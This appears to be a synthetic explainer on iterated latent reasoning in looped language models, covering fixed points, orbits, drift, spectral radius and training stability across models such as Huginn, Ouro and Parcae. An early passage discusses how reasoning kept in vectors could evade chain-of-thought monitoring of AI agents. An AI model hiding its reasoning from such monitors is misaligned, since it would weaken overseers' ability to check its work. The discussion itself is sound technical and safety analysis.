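# Convergence, Fixed Points and Halting in Iterated Latent Reasoning

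## What is iterated latent reasoning, and what would settling mean?

Iterated latent reasoning lets a neural network do more computation on a problem without growing larger or writing out intermediate steps. An ordinary language model passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and then predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its latent state through one block of layers several times, using the same weights each time, before predicting the next token. The latent state is a set of vectors, one for each position in the text, and each pass through the block is an iteration.

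The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and for several years researchers tried it mostly at modest scale. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Commercial developers have since taken up the method. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reported that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of its Astra model. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, the Chinese company Z.ai adapted a pretrained model of 750 billion parameters to run a block of 28 layers twice, and released it as GLM-5.4.

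An ordinary stack of layers ends after the last layer, but a repeated block can keep running, so somebody has to choose the number of iterations or train the model to choose it. This choice is difficult because some latent states never settle, and others can settle on a wrong answer.

### From prompt to answer

Huginn has a layout that several later models share. A *prelude* of two layers converts the prompt into vectors, e. A repeated block of four layers starts from a latent state s(0) filled with random numbers; at each iteration it takes in the current state together with e and outputs a new state. After the last iteration a *coda* of two layers converts the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With P, R and C for the three parts and r for the number of iterations:

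e = P(prompt)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

output = C(s(r))

With r = 32, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although the model stores weights for only eight layers. Huginn runs the iterations again for each token it generates.

Most reasoning models get their extra computation from chain of thought, in which the model generates intermediate steps as text and then takes that text as further input. A person or a monitoring program can read these steps. A looped model instead keeps the work between one token and the next in vectors, which interpretability research can so far decode only in part.

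Geiping and colleagues give several reasons to prefer reasoning in vectors. Training needs no worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the model needs less memory because it does not fill a long context with written reasoning, and some kinds of thinking, such as spatial thinking, may be hard to put into words. However, companies currently check AI agents partly by reading their chains of thought, and several safety researchers told Kahn or wrote publicly that looping could weaken this check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible.

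Looping hides computation to varying degrees. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer network runs its middle two layers three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which is as much processing as an ordinary eight-layer network does between tokens. Pachocki uses the same count to defend Astra, putting the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The comparison is fair if the number of iterations stays where the developer set it. It is less reassuring if an operator can raise that number after training, which the weights of an ordinary stack do not allow.

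A model can also use both methods. Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, includes "Thinking" versions that generate a chain of thought and iterate on each token.

### Where the prompt enters

Looped models differ in whether the repeated block receives the prompt more than once. In Ouro, the model from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the block receives it only once. The prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) serve as the first latent state, and the full stack of 24 layers, or 48 in the larger model, then rewrites that state four times. Once the first iteration has begun, the only information available about the prompt is what remains in the state.

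Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted models all start from a random state and receive the encoded prompt again at every iteration, a design called input injection. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, designed to keep the latent state from exploding during training. The retrofitted models come from *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took pretrained models such as Llama-3.2-1B, kept the early layers as a prelude and some later ones as the repeated block and coda, discarded the layers in between, and trained the result further.

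Geiping and colleagues explain input injection by comparing it to gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function by moving downhill in small steps. Each step has to use the data that define the function. If the procedure used the data only at the start, its result would depend on where it began. The random start has a related purpose, because a model that begins somewhere different each time has to learn to reach the same answer regardless.

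The models also differ in training depth, the number of iterations they train with. Ouro always trains with four and is scored on its prediction after each. Huginn trains with a random number, which averages 32 and is occasionally much larger, and is scored only on its final prediction. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, models with input injection learn to reach the right token from any start at any sufficient depth, while Ouro learns to reach it within a fixed number of iterations. Ouro also learns a rule for when to stop. The retrofitted models have no such rule, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes, and run for as many iterations as the user sets.

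A separate line of work uses the same principle in very small networks that solve puzzles. Unlike language models, these networks take in a whole Sudoku grid or maze and output a whole solved one. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which couples a fast network that receives the puzzle at each update with a slow one that updates only after the fast one has run several times. Six such updates make up a *segment*, and the model runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the state where the last one ended. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the pair with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM revises a working state six times and then a proposed answer once, running this cycle three times per segment. On a set of very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87% and HRM 55%.

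| Model | Parameters | Input enters | Repeated block | Training depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | once | 24 or 48 layers | 4, fixed | Zhu and colleagues |
| LoopUS (converted from Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | once | 25 layers | up to 20 | Olszowiec and colleagues |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | every iteration | 4 layers | mean 32, random | Geiping and colleagues |
| Parcae | 1.3 billion | every iteration | 8 layers | mean 8, random | Olszowiec and colleagues |
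| Retrofitted Llama | cut from about 1 billion | every iteration | 4 layers in one version | mean 32, random | McLeish and colleagues |
| HRM | 27 million | every fast update | two networks of 4 layers | up to 16 segments of 6 updates | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | every working-state update | 2 layers | up to 16 segments of 21 updates | Jolicoeur-Martineau |

Iteration counts are not directly comparable across the rows. One iteration of the larger Ouro model goes through 48 layers, the same number as twelve iterations of Huginn. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) similarly argues that an iteration count means little unless the update rule is also specified.

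### Fixed points, orbits and drift

A state that consists of a single number already shows most of what can happen. Let

z(t+1) = a z(t) + x

where z(t) is the state after t iterations, x stands for the injected prompt, and a is the share of the old state that carries over. Looped transformers come closer to this than one might expect. Prairie and colleagues write their update as h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e), with matrices in place of a single number and a nonlinear term R that contains the transformer layers.

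A fixed point is a state that the map sends to itself. Here it is z* = x / (1 − a), provided a is not 1. Subtracting z* from both sides of the update gives

z(t+1) − z* = a (z(t) − z*)

so every iteration multiplies the distance to the fixed point by a. Now set x = 1 and start from z(0) = 0.

| a | First four states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 | settles at 10, slowly |
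| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | alternates around 2/3 while settling |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates forever |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | drifts |
| 1.1 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.641 | drifts in growing steps |

With a = 0.5, the state comes within 1% of its fixed point in 7 iterations, because 0.5 to the seventh power is just under 0.01. With a = 0.9, it takes 44. Both settle in the mathematical sense, but a model that stopped after eight iterations would leave the slower one only 57% of the way there. In the last row, where a = 1.1, there is a fixed point at −10 but the state moves away from it, so the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that iteration will reach it.

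Drift is continued movement in roughly one direction, as in the last two rows. An orbit is bounded motion that keeps turning or alternating, as with a = −1. A state of two numbers can also orbit by rotating about a point. Suppose each iteration turns the state by 90 degrees about the origin and then adds (1, 0). From (0, 0) the state visits (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and repeats this square. The square's centre, (0.5, 0.5), is a fixed point that the state never reaches. If each turn also shrank the distance to the centre by a tenth, the state would spiral inward and settle. Trained looped models show settling, orbits and drift.

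Real latent states have thousands of numbers per token, and the block that acts on them is not linear, so no single a describes it. The Jacobian takes the place of a. It is a matrix, computed at a given state, whose entries are the rates at which each number in the new state changes when one number in the old state changes. Its real eigenvalues are the factors by which the block stretches, shrinks or flips small disturbances along particular directions, and its pairs of complex eigenvalues correspond to rotations. The largest absolute eigenvalue is called the spectral radius. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, nearby states return to that point. If it is above 1, some small disturbance grows. If it is exactly 1, it doesn't determine the outcome, since the drift with a = 1, the alternation with a = −1 and the circuit of the square all have a spectral radius of 1.

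The spectral radius describes how a disturbance grows or shrinks over many iterations, but it does not limit how much a single iteration can amplify it. For example, a map that sends (u, v) to (0.5u + 10v, 0.5v) has a spectral radius of 0.5, so disturbances eventually fade, but one iteration turns a disturbance of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). The operator norm is the most that one iteration can stretch a disturbance. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that the spectral radius and the operator norm were far apart in a looped transformer.

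*Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2022) applies Banach's fixed-point theorem to networks of this kind. The theorem guarantees that if a map multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some constant below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and iteration converges to it from any start. If a network meets this condition and has input injection, its fixed point depends on the prompt but not on the random start, as in the one-number example, where the fixed point is x / (1 − a) for every z(0).

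The same guarantee would be harmful in a model that receives the prompt only once, because repeated steps would erase the prompt's content. Without x, the map is z(t+1) = a z(t), with the prompt as z(0), and for any a between −1 and 1 the state shrinks towards zero whatever the prompt was. If Ouro's block met Banach's condition over all states, every prompt of a given length would eventually lead to the same state and the same prediction. To avoid this, such a model has to stop early enough or use a block that does not contract everywhere, so that different prompts can settle in different states.

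Settling also applies to the block as a whole. Its layers can each keep changing the state, as long as the state leaving the last layer equals the one that entered the first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that each layer then has its own fixed point. The state follows the same path through the block at every iteration, which the paper calls a cyclic fixed point.

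Deep equilibrium models define their output as a fixed point. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) uses a root-finding algorithm to solve z* = f(z*, x) directly. The algorithm stops when f(z, x) and z differ by less than a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. The solution is what an infinite number of repeated layers would produce if they converged. Looped language models instead decode the state they have when the iterations end, whether or not it is a fixed point.

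### What can stop changing

A looped model decodes its state into probabilities and then picks the most likely option, so "it has stopped changing" can refer to the latent state, the output distribution or the top answer. Olszowiec and colleagues measure each separately. They measure change in the state as the size of the difference between successive iterations, and change in the distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the top answer, they count how often the most likely token changes and record the decision iteration, which is the first iteration after which that token never changes again.

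If the state does not change at all between iterations, neither do the distribution and the top answer, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens scores of 2 and 1, which translate into probabilities of 73% and 27%, and some iterations later gives them scores of 4 and 1, or 95% and 5%. The top answer stayed the same throughout, while the distribution and the state both changed. The state can also change without affecting the distribution. If the decoder first rescales the state to a standard length, a state that grows longer in the same direction yields the same probabilities every time.

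The answer can still change when the state has *nearly* stopped moving. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a very small movement can swap their order. The decision iteration can be identified only in hindsight, because a token that has led for five iterations may lose its lead in the sixth.

"Answer" also means different things in different models. In HRM and TRM, it is the complete grid, so changing one cell changes the answer. In a language model, the top answer at any moment is usually just the next token, and the solution to a problem may take hundreds of tokens. The top choice for every token can stop changing early in that token's iterations while the full solution is still undetermined.

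Whether a model settles is separate from whether its answer is right. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* distinguishes whether the state stays bounded, whether a fixed point is stable against small disturbances, and whether the model performs its task after a given number of iterations. One model trained for the paper gives useful answers at its set depth without reaching a fixed point.

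## Do the latent states settle, orbit or drift?

The latent states of trained language models can settle, orbit or drift. In the best-studied models with input injection, almost every token's state settles, and a small fraction orbit or drift. The latent states of Ouro, which receives the prompt only once, drift.

### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Huginn's training loss depends only on its final prediction, so it doesn't directly reward states that settle. To see how the states behave, Geiping and colleagues gave the model a harmful question, ran it for 128 iterations, and took each token's last state as an approximate resting point. They then plotted the distance from that point to the token's state at every earlier iteration.

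The latent states settled at different speeds for different tokens. They settled especially slowly on the key part of the question, about having "really wronged" someone, and at the start of the model's reply. Three identical tokens, each a dot, behaved differently, so the speed depends on the context as well as the token. For the token "school", the distance rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily. Huginn was always trained with the same number of iterations for every token in a sequence, so it was not explicitly trained to produce these differences.

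Geiping and colleagues also plotted the paths of single tokens. Many paths converged to a point. The token "3", in a school mathematics problem about a 3-egg omelette, fell into an orbit, as did words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the response. The token "wrong" moved steadily in one direction, a pattern the researchers call a slider. They suggest that orbits may serve a similar purpose to the periodic patterns that ordinary transformers sometimes use for arithmetic, and that a slider could count iterations. They base both suggestions on the shapes of the paths and did not test whether disturbing the motion changes the answer.

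Restarting the model from several different states produced the same orbits, fixed points and drifts. The motion therefore comes from the prompt and the weights rather than the random starting state, although this does not establish that it would continue forever.

### What the plots can hide

Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, too many to plot directly, so Geiping and colleagues reduced them with principal component analysis. They pooled the states of all tokens in the sequence at all iterations and found the direction along which the states spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. They plotted the states along the first six directions, two at a time, in three flat plots.

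Such a plot does not show movement along the other 5,274 directions. All the tokens together determine the plotted directions, so a token that moves in an unusual direction can look stationary.

A plot of finitely many iterations can also make a slow spiral look like an orbit. Suppose each iteration rotates the state about a centre and brings it 1% closer. After 64 iterations, the state is still 53% as far from the centre as it was at the start, so its path looks like a thick ring even though it will eventually settle. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the orbits that researchers have reported support the computation or are slowly fading disturbances that delay settling after everything else has converged.

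The path of the latent state can turn while the state settles. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) measured the length and direction of each change in the state of a model with several separate repeated blocks of one or two layers. The changes usually became small within 5 to 10 iterations. But late in training, the cosine between successive changes was about 0.5 to 0.65, so the path turned by roughly 50 to 60 degrees at every iteration.

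### Four models over 128 iterations

Blayney and colleagues measured distances in the full space, which avoids the problem of projection. They ran Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a retrofitted Llama and the 770-million-parameter Parcae on 256 random school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each layer in the repeated block, they recorded how far its output was from its output in the 128th iteration. The distance fell rapidly and stayed low in Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's states kept moving.

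The distance to the 128th state is always zero at iteration 128, so only the shape of the curve is informative. If the state settles, the distance falls to near zero early and stays there, whereas if the state drifts, the distance is still falling at the end.

Blayney and colleagues found that the change in Ouro's state from one iteration to the next kept falling to a low level, even though the state never came to rest. Small movements can still add up to a large distance if they point the same way. For example, if the movement at iteration t has length 1/t, the 100th is only 0.01 long, but the next hundred add up to about 0.69, and the total grows without limit. A small change between two iterations is therefore weak evidence that a state has reached a fixed point.

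Ouro was trained with four iterations, so most of this test was far outside its training range. Each layer still distributed attention in much the same way in each of the first eight iterations, but this consistency was lost in later iterations.

### How rare orbits are

Blayney and colleagues measured how common Geiping and colleagues' orbits and sliders are by classifying every token in the GSM8K test set. They compared a token's state after each iteration with its state after the 128th, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A token counted as having reached a fixed point if at least 90% of its states had a similarity of 0.95 or more. The remaining tokens counted as orbits if their similarity went through at least two full cycles with a swing of 0.05 or more, and as sliders if it rose steadily by more than 0.05 over the whole run.

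| Model | Text before the problem | Tokens without a fixed point | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | long persona prompt | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Huginn | padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |
| Huginn | none | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Huginn | short mathematics prompt | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Retrofitted Llama | none | 0.00% | 0.08% |

The long persona prompt describes Huginn as a careful and deliberate assistant. Geiping and colleagues used it for their orbit plots, so their examples came from the condition in which orbits are most common. Even with this prompt, only about 1 token in 700 failed to reach a fixed point. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, which suggests that the prompt's content matters as well as its length.

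The percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at example trajectories. Other thresholds changed the numbers considerably, but orbits and sliders remained rare and the persona prompt still made them more common. The test also counts a state as settled if it circles within 18 degrees of its final direction, the angle that corresponds to a similarity of 0.95. The finding that orbits are rare in these models therefore applies only to large orbits, and the frequency of small ones is unknown.

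### Each layer has its own fixed point

A small example shows how a cyclic fixed point arises. Suppose that a block has two layers and the state is a single number. The first layer halves the number and adds 4, and the second subtracts 3. Together they turn x into 0.5x + 1, which has a fixed point at 2. Starting from 0, the two layers give:

| Iteration | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
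| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| limit | 5 | 2 |

In the limit, the first layer always turns 2 into 5 and the second always turns 5 back into 2.

The general proof by Blayney and colleagues follows the same pattern. Let B₁ and B₂ be the two layers and X a fixed point of the block, so that B₂(B₁(X)) = X. Call the state between the layers Y = B₁(X). Starting from Y and going once around the block gives

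B₁(B₂(Y)) = B₁(B₂(B₁(X))) = B₁(X) = Y

so Y also returns to itself. Repeating the argument covers a block with any number of layers. At a cyclic fixed point, then, the state at any given layer is the same in every iteration. In an orbit, the state that leaves the block differs from one iteration to the next.

Attention has to stabilize along with the state. A layer works out how much weight each token gives to earlier tokens by applying fixed matrices to its input, so the same input always produces the same pattern. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound for small changes too:

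change in attention pattern ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in state

Here B is an upper limit on the size of the layer's input, κ is the size of the product of the two matrices that compute attention scores, and d is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens. As the state settles, the right-hand side goes to zero. In comparisons over eight iterations, each layer's pattern most closely resembled that layer's own patterns in other iterations, which is consistent with the bound.

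The settled routine often resembles that of an ordinary network. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compared this profile with that of a network that runs each layer once. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. For Huginn it was −0.24, so a model can settle into a stable routine that differs from the usual one. On the problem that produced Huginn's largest orbit, the spread of attention stayed broadly constant while the state circled. This is some evidence against the idea that large orbits reorganize the computation, though they could still play a subtler role.

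### Tokens settle at different depths

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II: Rethinking at Fixed Points*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured when individual tokens settle. They counted a token as settled once the size of each change to its state stayed below 2% of the size of the previous state through the 32nd iteration. They used a model of about 100 million parameters with Huginn's general layout, trained with an average of five iterations.

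All but two of the 13,709 token positions in eight text samples settled. The rank correlation between a token's position and the depth at which it settled was only 0.14 overall, and ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 in individual samples. Tokens need not settle in reading order, even though each can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A token's state cannot stop changing completely while the earlier states it uses are still changing, but its movement can fall below a 2% threshold if it gives those states little weight or if their remaining movement is small.

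Whether the states count as settled depends heavily on the threshold. Over a longer run of 64 iterations, the median token in this model settled at iteration 7 by the 2% criterion. Huang and colleagues also applied a much stricter test to 304 passages of about 1,500 tokens. It allowed up to 1,024 iterations and required every token to change by no more than 0.001% for eight iterations in a row, with further checks to exclude cycles. Only 191 passages passed, and their opening text needed a median of 114 iterations. A single slow token is enough to fail a passage, so most tokens in the other 113 may still have settled.

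### Why developers want fixed points

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) argues for stable fixed points because they let a model run longer without oscillating or diverging. It also treats reasoning as complete when the model reaches one, although a settled answer can be wrong. Huang and colleagues give a more practical reason. If the state has nearly stopped changing, its final value can stand in for the whole path, so several operations need fewer computing resources.

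Whether the latent states settle affects how much memory training needs. To adjust the weights, the training program normally works backwards through every iteration, so it has to keep all the intermediate results in memory. Near a stable fixed point, the earlier an iteration is, the less it influences the result, so the program can go back through only the last few. In a 400-million-parameter model trained at varying depths, going back through four or more iterations gave a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) within 1% of that from going back through all of them.

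Backpropagating through only the last few iterations also encourages the latent state to settle. Huang and colleagues trained small models with exactly five iterations and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when training had backpropagated through all five iterations, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated through only the last two. They argue that the shortened procedure cannot train early iterations for specialised roles. It can only train the block to predict well from whatever state it receives, which favours states that further iterations leave unchanged. The method failed without input injection, because the pressure to settle then erases the prompt from the state. Perplexity at five iterations was 1,046, compared with 40 under full backpropagation.

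Settled states can also save memory. While generating text, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token so that later tokens can attend to them. A looped model ordinarily stores a new set for each iteration. If the states have settled, it can keep only the last set, which at five iterations cuts the memory for keys and values to a third. How much accuracy this loses depends on how the model was trained. Huang and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with varying numbers of iterations, fell from 50.3% to 47.9% on GSM8K when it kept only the last set. A similar model always trained with five iterations fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. They also cite earlier work in which the same change barely affected Huginn but made Ouro's accuracy collapse.

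Fixed points can also speed up prefilling, the processing of the prompt before generation begins. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the final state without iterating. This made processing prompts of about 8,000 tokens up to 1.79 times as fast, but average scores across seven tasks fell by 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. In reinforcement learning, reusing final states saved during generation halved the time spent scoring answers and computing weight changes.

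None of these savings requires an exact fixed point, so the state can still be moving slightly. Keeping only the last keys and values worked after five iterations, even though strict convergence took more than a hundred.

### An orbit that carries the answer

Some tasks are easier to solve with a state that keeps moving. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained a small looped model with a single repeated layer and input injection on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They scored the answer for a string of n digits after exactly n iterations during training. The training strings had at most 21 digits, but the model was right on every test string of 40 digits.

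The researchers then gave the model the alternating string 0101… and tracked the state used to produce its answer. After a brief initial period, the state cycled through four positions. States four iterations apart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the cycle repeated closely but not exactly.

A period of four fits the task. If the model processes one digit per iteration, the running parity of 0101 goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. The current digit and the running parity form four different pairs: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

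To test whether the positions carried the answer, Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a lookup that assigned the state at the last iteration to the nearest of the four positions and returned the parity associated with it. The lookup was right on all the held-out alternating strings, including ones longer than any in training. On the ordinary 40-digit test strings, it reached about 93% without readjustment. The four positions therefore contain most of the information the model uses, but the lookup tests only prediction and does not show what would happen if the state were moved to a different position.

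This orbit is useful because the model stops at a known iteration. One more iteration would move the state to a position that may represent the opposite answer. A rule that halts the model only when the state settles would never halt it.

Kaissis and colleagues also looked for evidence that a chat model with 328 million parameters tracks its position in the sequence of iterations. They estimated how strongly training on GSM8K problems had affected each iteration when the model worked on new problems. The effect grew roughly geometrically towards the end, whatever the total number of iterations, and the last iteration usually accounted for at least half of the total effect. They hypothesize that the latent state contains an iteration counter, much as Geiping and colleagues proposed for sliders.

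Settling is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require a counter. The estimate depends on gradients, which travel backwards from the last iteration. If each pass through the block halves them, the last iteration contributes about half of the total and the last four contribute about 94%, however many iterations the model runs.

### Which designs settle

The latent states typically settle in language models that receive the prompt at every iteration and train with a varying number of iterations, such as Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted models. They typically drift in Ouro, which receives the prompt once and always trains with four iterations. Large orbits appear occasionally in Huginn, and a regular orbit appeared in a small model whose task rewards keeping time.

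The behavior of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, suggests a similar division. Olszowiec and colleagues found that heads keep their roles across iterations in every model they examined, but their behavior shifts slightly in Ouro and LoopUS and barely changes in the models with input injection.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) translated intermediate states into words. Given a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn's state by the second or third iteration and stayed readable through all 16. Ouro loses this kind of content at the end of each iteration and derives it again in the next.

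These comparisons cannot show which design feature is responsible, because Ouro differs from the other models in several ways, including how it normalizes its states. Blayney and colleagues' tests on untrained networks separate some of these features. Varying the training depth does not seem to be enough by itself to make the state contract. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured whether applying a block repeatedly contracts the state, with values below 1 indicating contraction. Huginn scored 0.892, while versions of another looped model, Sona, including one trained further at randomly varying depths, scored between 1.053 and 1.069.

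*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* cites work in which looped transformers had the same architecture, training objective and task performance, but the latent states of some settled while those of others kept rotating. A model's design therefore allows a reasonable first guess about how its states will move, but the trained weights determine how they actually do.

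## What decides whether a loop converges, and how fast?

A looped model's design, training and random initialisation all affect whether its latent state converges. Design is the easiest to analyse because part of the update is linear.

### The linear part of the update

Leaving out R, the nonlinear term that contains the transformer layers, reduces Parcae's update to a matrix version of the one-number example:

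x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e

If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the simplified system settles at a single fixed point from any start.

Without input injection, the radius is exactly 1. A transformer layer computes a change and adds it to its input, so the old state carries over in full. A is therefore the identity matrix, and the linear part does not shrink disturbances. Prairie and colleagues point out that adding the prompt to the state at every iteration does not help, because A is still the identity matrix. Huginn instead concatenates the state and the encoded prompt and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes the two. A is the half of that matrix that acts on the state, and its radius can take any value.

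Blayney and colleagues prove that the usual random starting weights tend to make this radius less than 1. If the entries of a large D × D matrix are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius about σ√D. Under Xavier initialization, a common way of choosing starting weights, the radius is about 0.82 for a mixing matrix of Huginn's shape.

To separate the effects of design from those of training, the same researchers built 12-layer models with random weights. They copied the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, tried each with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Normalization rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. Every version without input injection was unstable. With input injection, most versions approached a fixed point, but Ouro's scheme remained unstable. Ouro's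 drift may therefore come from two features of its design, the lack of input injection and the way it normalizes.

In one version without injection, the state grew without limit, so each new contribution changed its direction less and less. This made the state appear to converge under cosine similarity, which ignores length and cannot detect this kind of divergence.

In trained models, Blayney and colleagues measured a radius for A of 0.24 in Huginn, 0.48 in a retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. All are far below 1, so training does not necessarily push A towards instability. The Huginn figure is less informative than the others because Huginn also normalizes the state, which the linear formula does not account for.

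### Why a radius below 1 is not enough

The transformer layers also respond to the state and can destabilize it. In the one-number case, the full update is z(t+1) = a z(t) + f(z(t)), where a z(t) is the linear part and f is the layers' contribution. Near a fixed point, each iteration multiplies a small disturbance by a + f′, where f′ is the slope of f at that point, so a alone does not determine whether the disturbance shrinks.

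Suppose a = 0.5 and f(z) = −2 tanh(z), a smooth function whose values stay between −2 and 2. Zero is a fixed point, but f has slope −2 there, so each iteration multiplies a small disturbance by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A state that starts near zero moves away and ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03.

Buehlmaier proves in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* that, in a simplified version of Parcae, a radius below 1 keeps the state bounded and guarantees at least one fixed point. Normalization limits the output of the transformer layers to some maximum size M for any state. If the linear part retains at most a fraction *a* of the old state, the state cannot end up farther from zero than M/(1 − *a*). The update is continuous and maps the ball of that radius into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The proof does not show that iteration reaches one.

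Sometimes a loop does not converge. Buehlmaier ran ten small networks with random weights for 20,000 iterations at each of five values of a. At each value, one or two of the ten were still orbiting at the end. In a larger test with a = 0.9 and 100 networks of each size, the share that failed to settle rose from 17–20% in the smaller networks to 29% in the largest, which had 256 numbers per token. Language models have thousands of numbers per token, but their weights are trained, so these percentages do not apply to them.

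A radius below 1 for the linear part is not necessary either, because the transformer layers can counteract an unstable A. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) trained small Sudoku networks, and in one of them the radius of the linear part reached 3.9. The Jacobian of that network's full update had an average radius of 0.96 on the puzzles for which the state converged.

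The spectral radius of the full Jacobian also determines how fast a state settles once it is close to a fixed point. In Buehlmaier's networks that settled, this radius averaged 0.84 when a was 0.3 and 0.99 when a was 0.95. It was higher for the larger a partly because it cannot be lower than a. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's numbers, so adding the same constant to all of them does not change the layers' output. Only the linear part acts on that constant, multiplying it by a at each iteration. In these networks, other directions shrank more slowly than this, so the radius was above a.

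In Parcae's design each channel, meaning each of the numbers in a token's state, can retain a different share. A single slow channel can then delay everything:

| Share retained by the 32 channels | Spectral radius of the full update | Iterations to settle |
|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.901 | 168 |
| 31 at 0.5, one at 0.99 | 0.991 | 1,535 |
| rising from 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.989 | 1,326 |
| all 0.99 | 0.997 | 5,014 |

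Near the fixed point, each iteration removes about 10% of what remains of the slowest-decaying disturbance in the first row and about 1% in the second. A channel that retains 99% of its value at each iteration can store information over many iterations, but it also takes many iterations to settle.

### Keeping A stable during training

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the radius of A low. Prairie and colleagues tracked it in Huginn-style models without state normalization. The runs whose training broke down learned a radius of 1 or more, while the successful runs stayed below 1.

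Parcae makes the unstable values impossible. A is diagonal, so each channel has its own retained share and the linear part does not mix channels. The share for channel i is

a(i) = exp(−Δ(i) · exp(λ(i)))

where λ(i) can be any number and Δ(i) is a positive step size, both learned. The inner exponential is always positive, so a(i) always lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1, values of −2, 0 and 2 for λ give shares of 0.87, 0.37 and 0.0006. Training can move λ as far as it likes without making the linear part unstable.

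The constraint made training much less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Prairie and colleagues tried five rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version that normalizes its state did so at the lowest two, and Parcae did so at all five. In a separate test on a 140-million-parameter model, constraining A alone turned a failed training run into a successful one, which is better evidence of cause than the correlation between failure and a high radius.

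Parcae also normalizes the encoded prompt, which prevented sudden jumps in the loss late in training, and draws a separate number of iterations for each text in a batch. In the 140-million-parameter model, drawing separate numbers cut the loss after one iteration from 8.99 to 3.38 but left the loss after eight almost unchanged.

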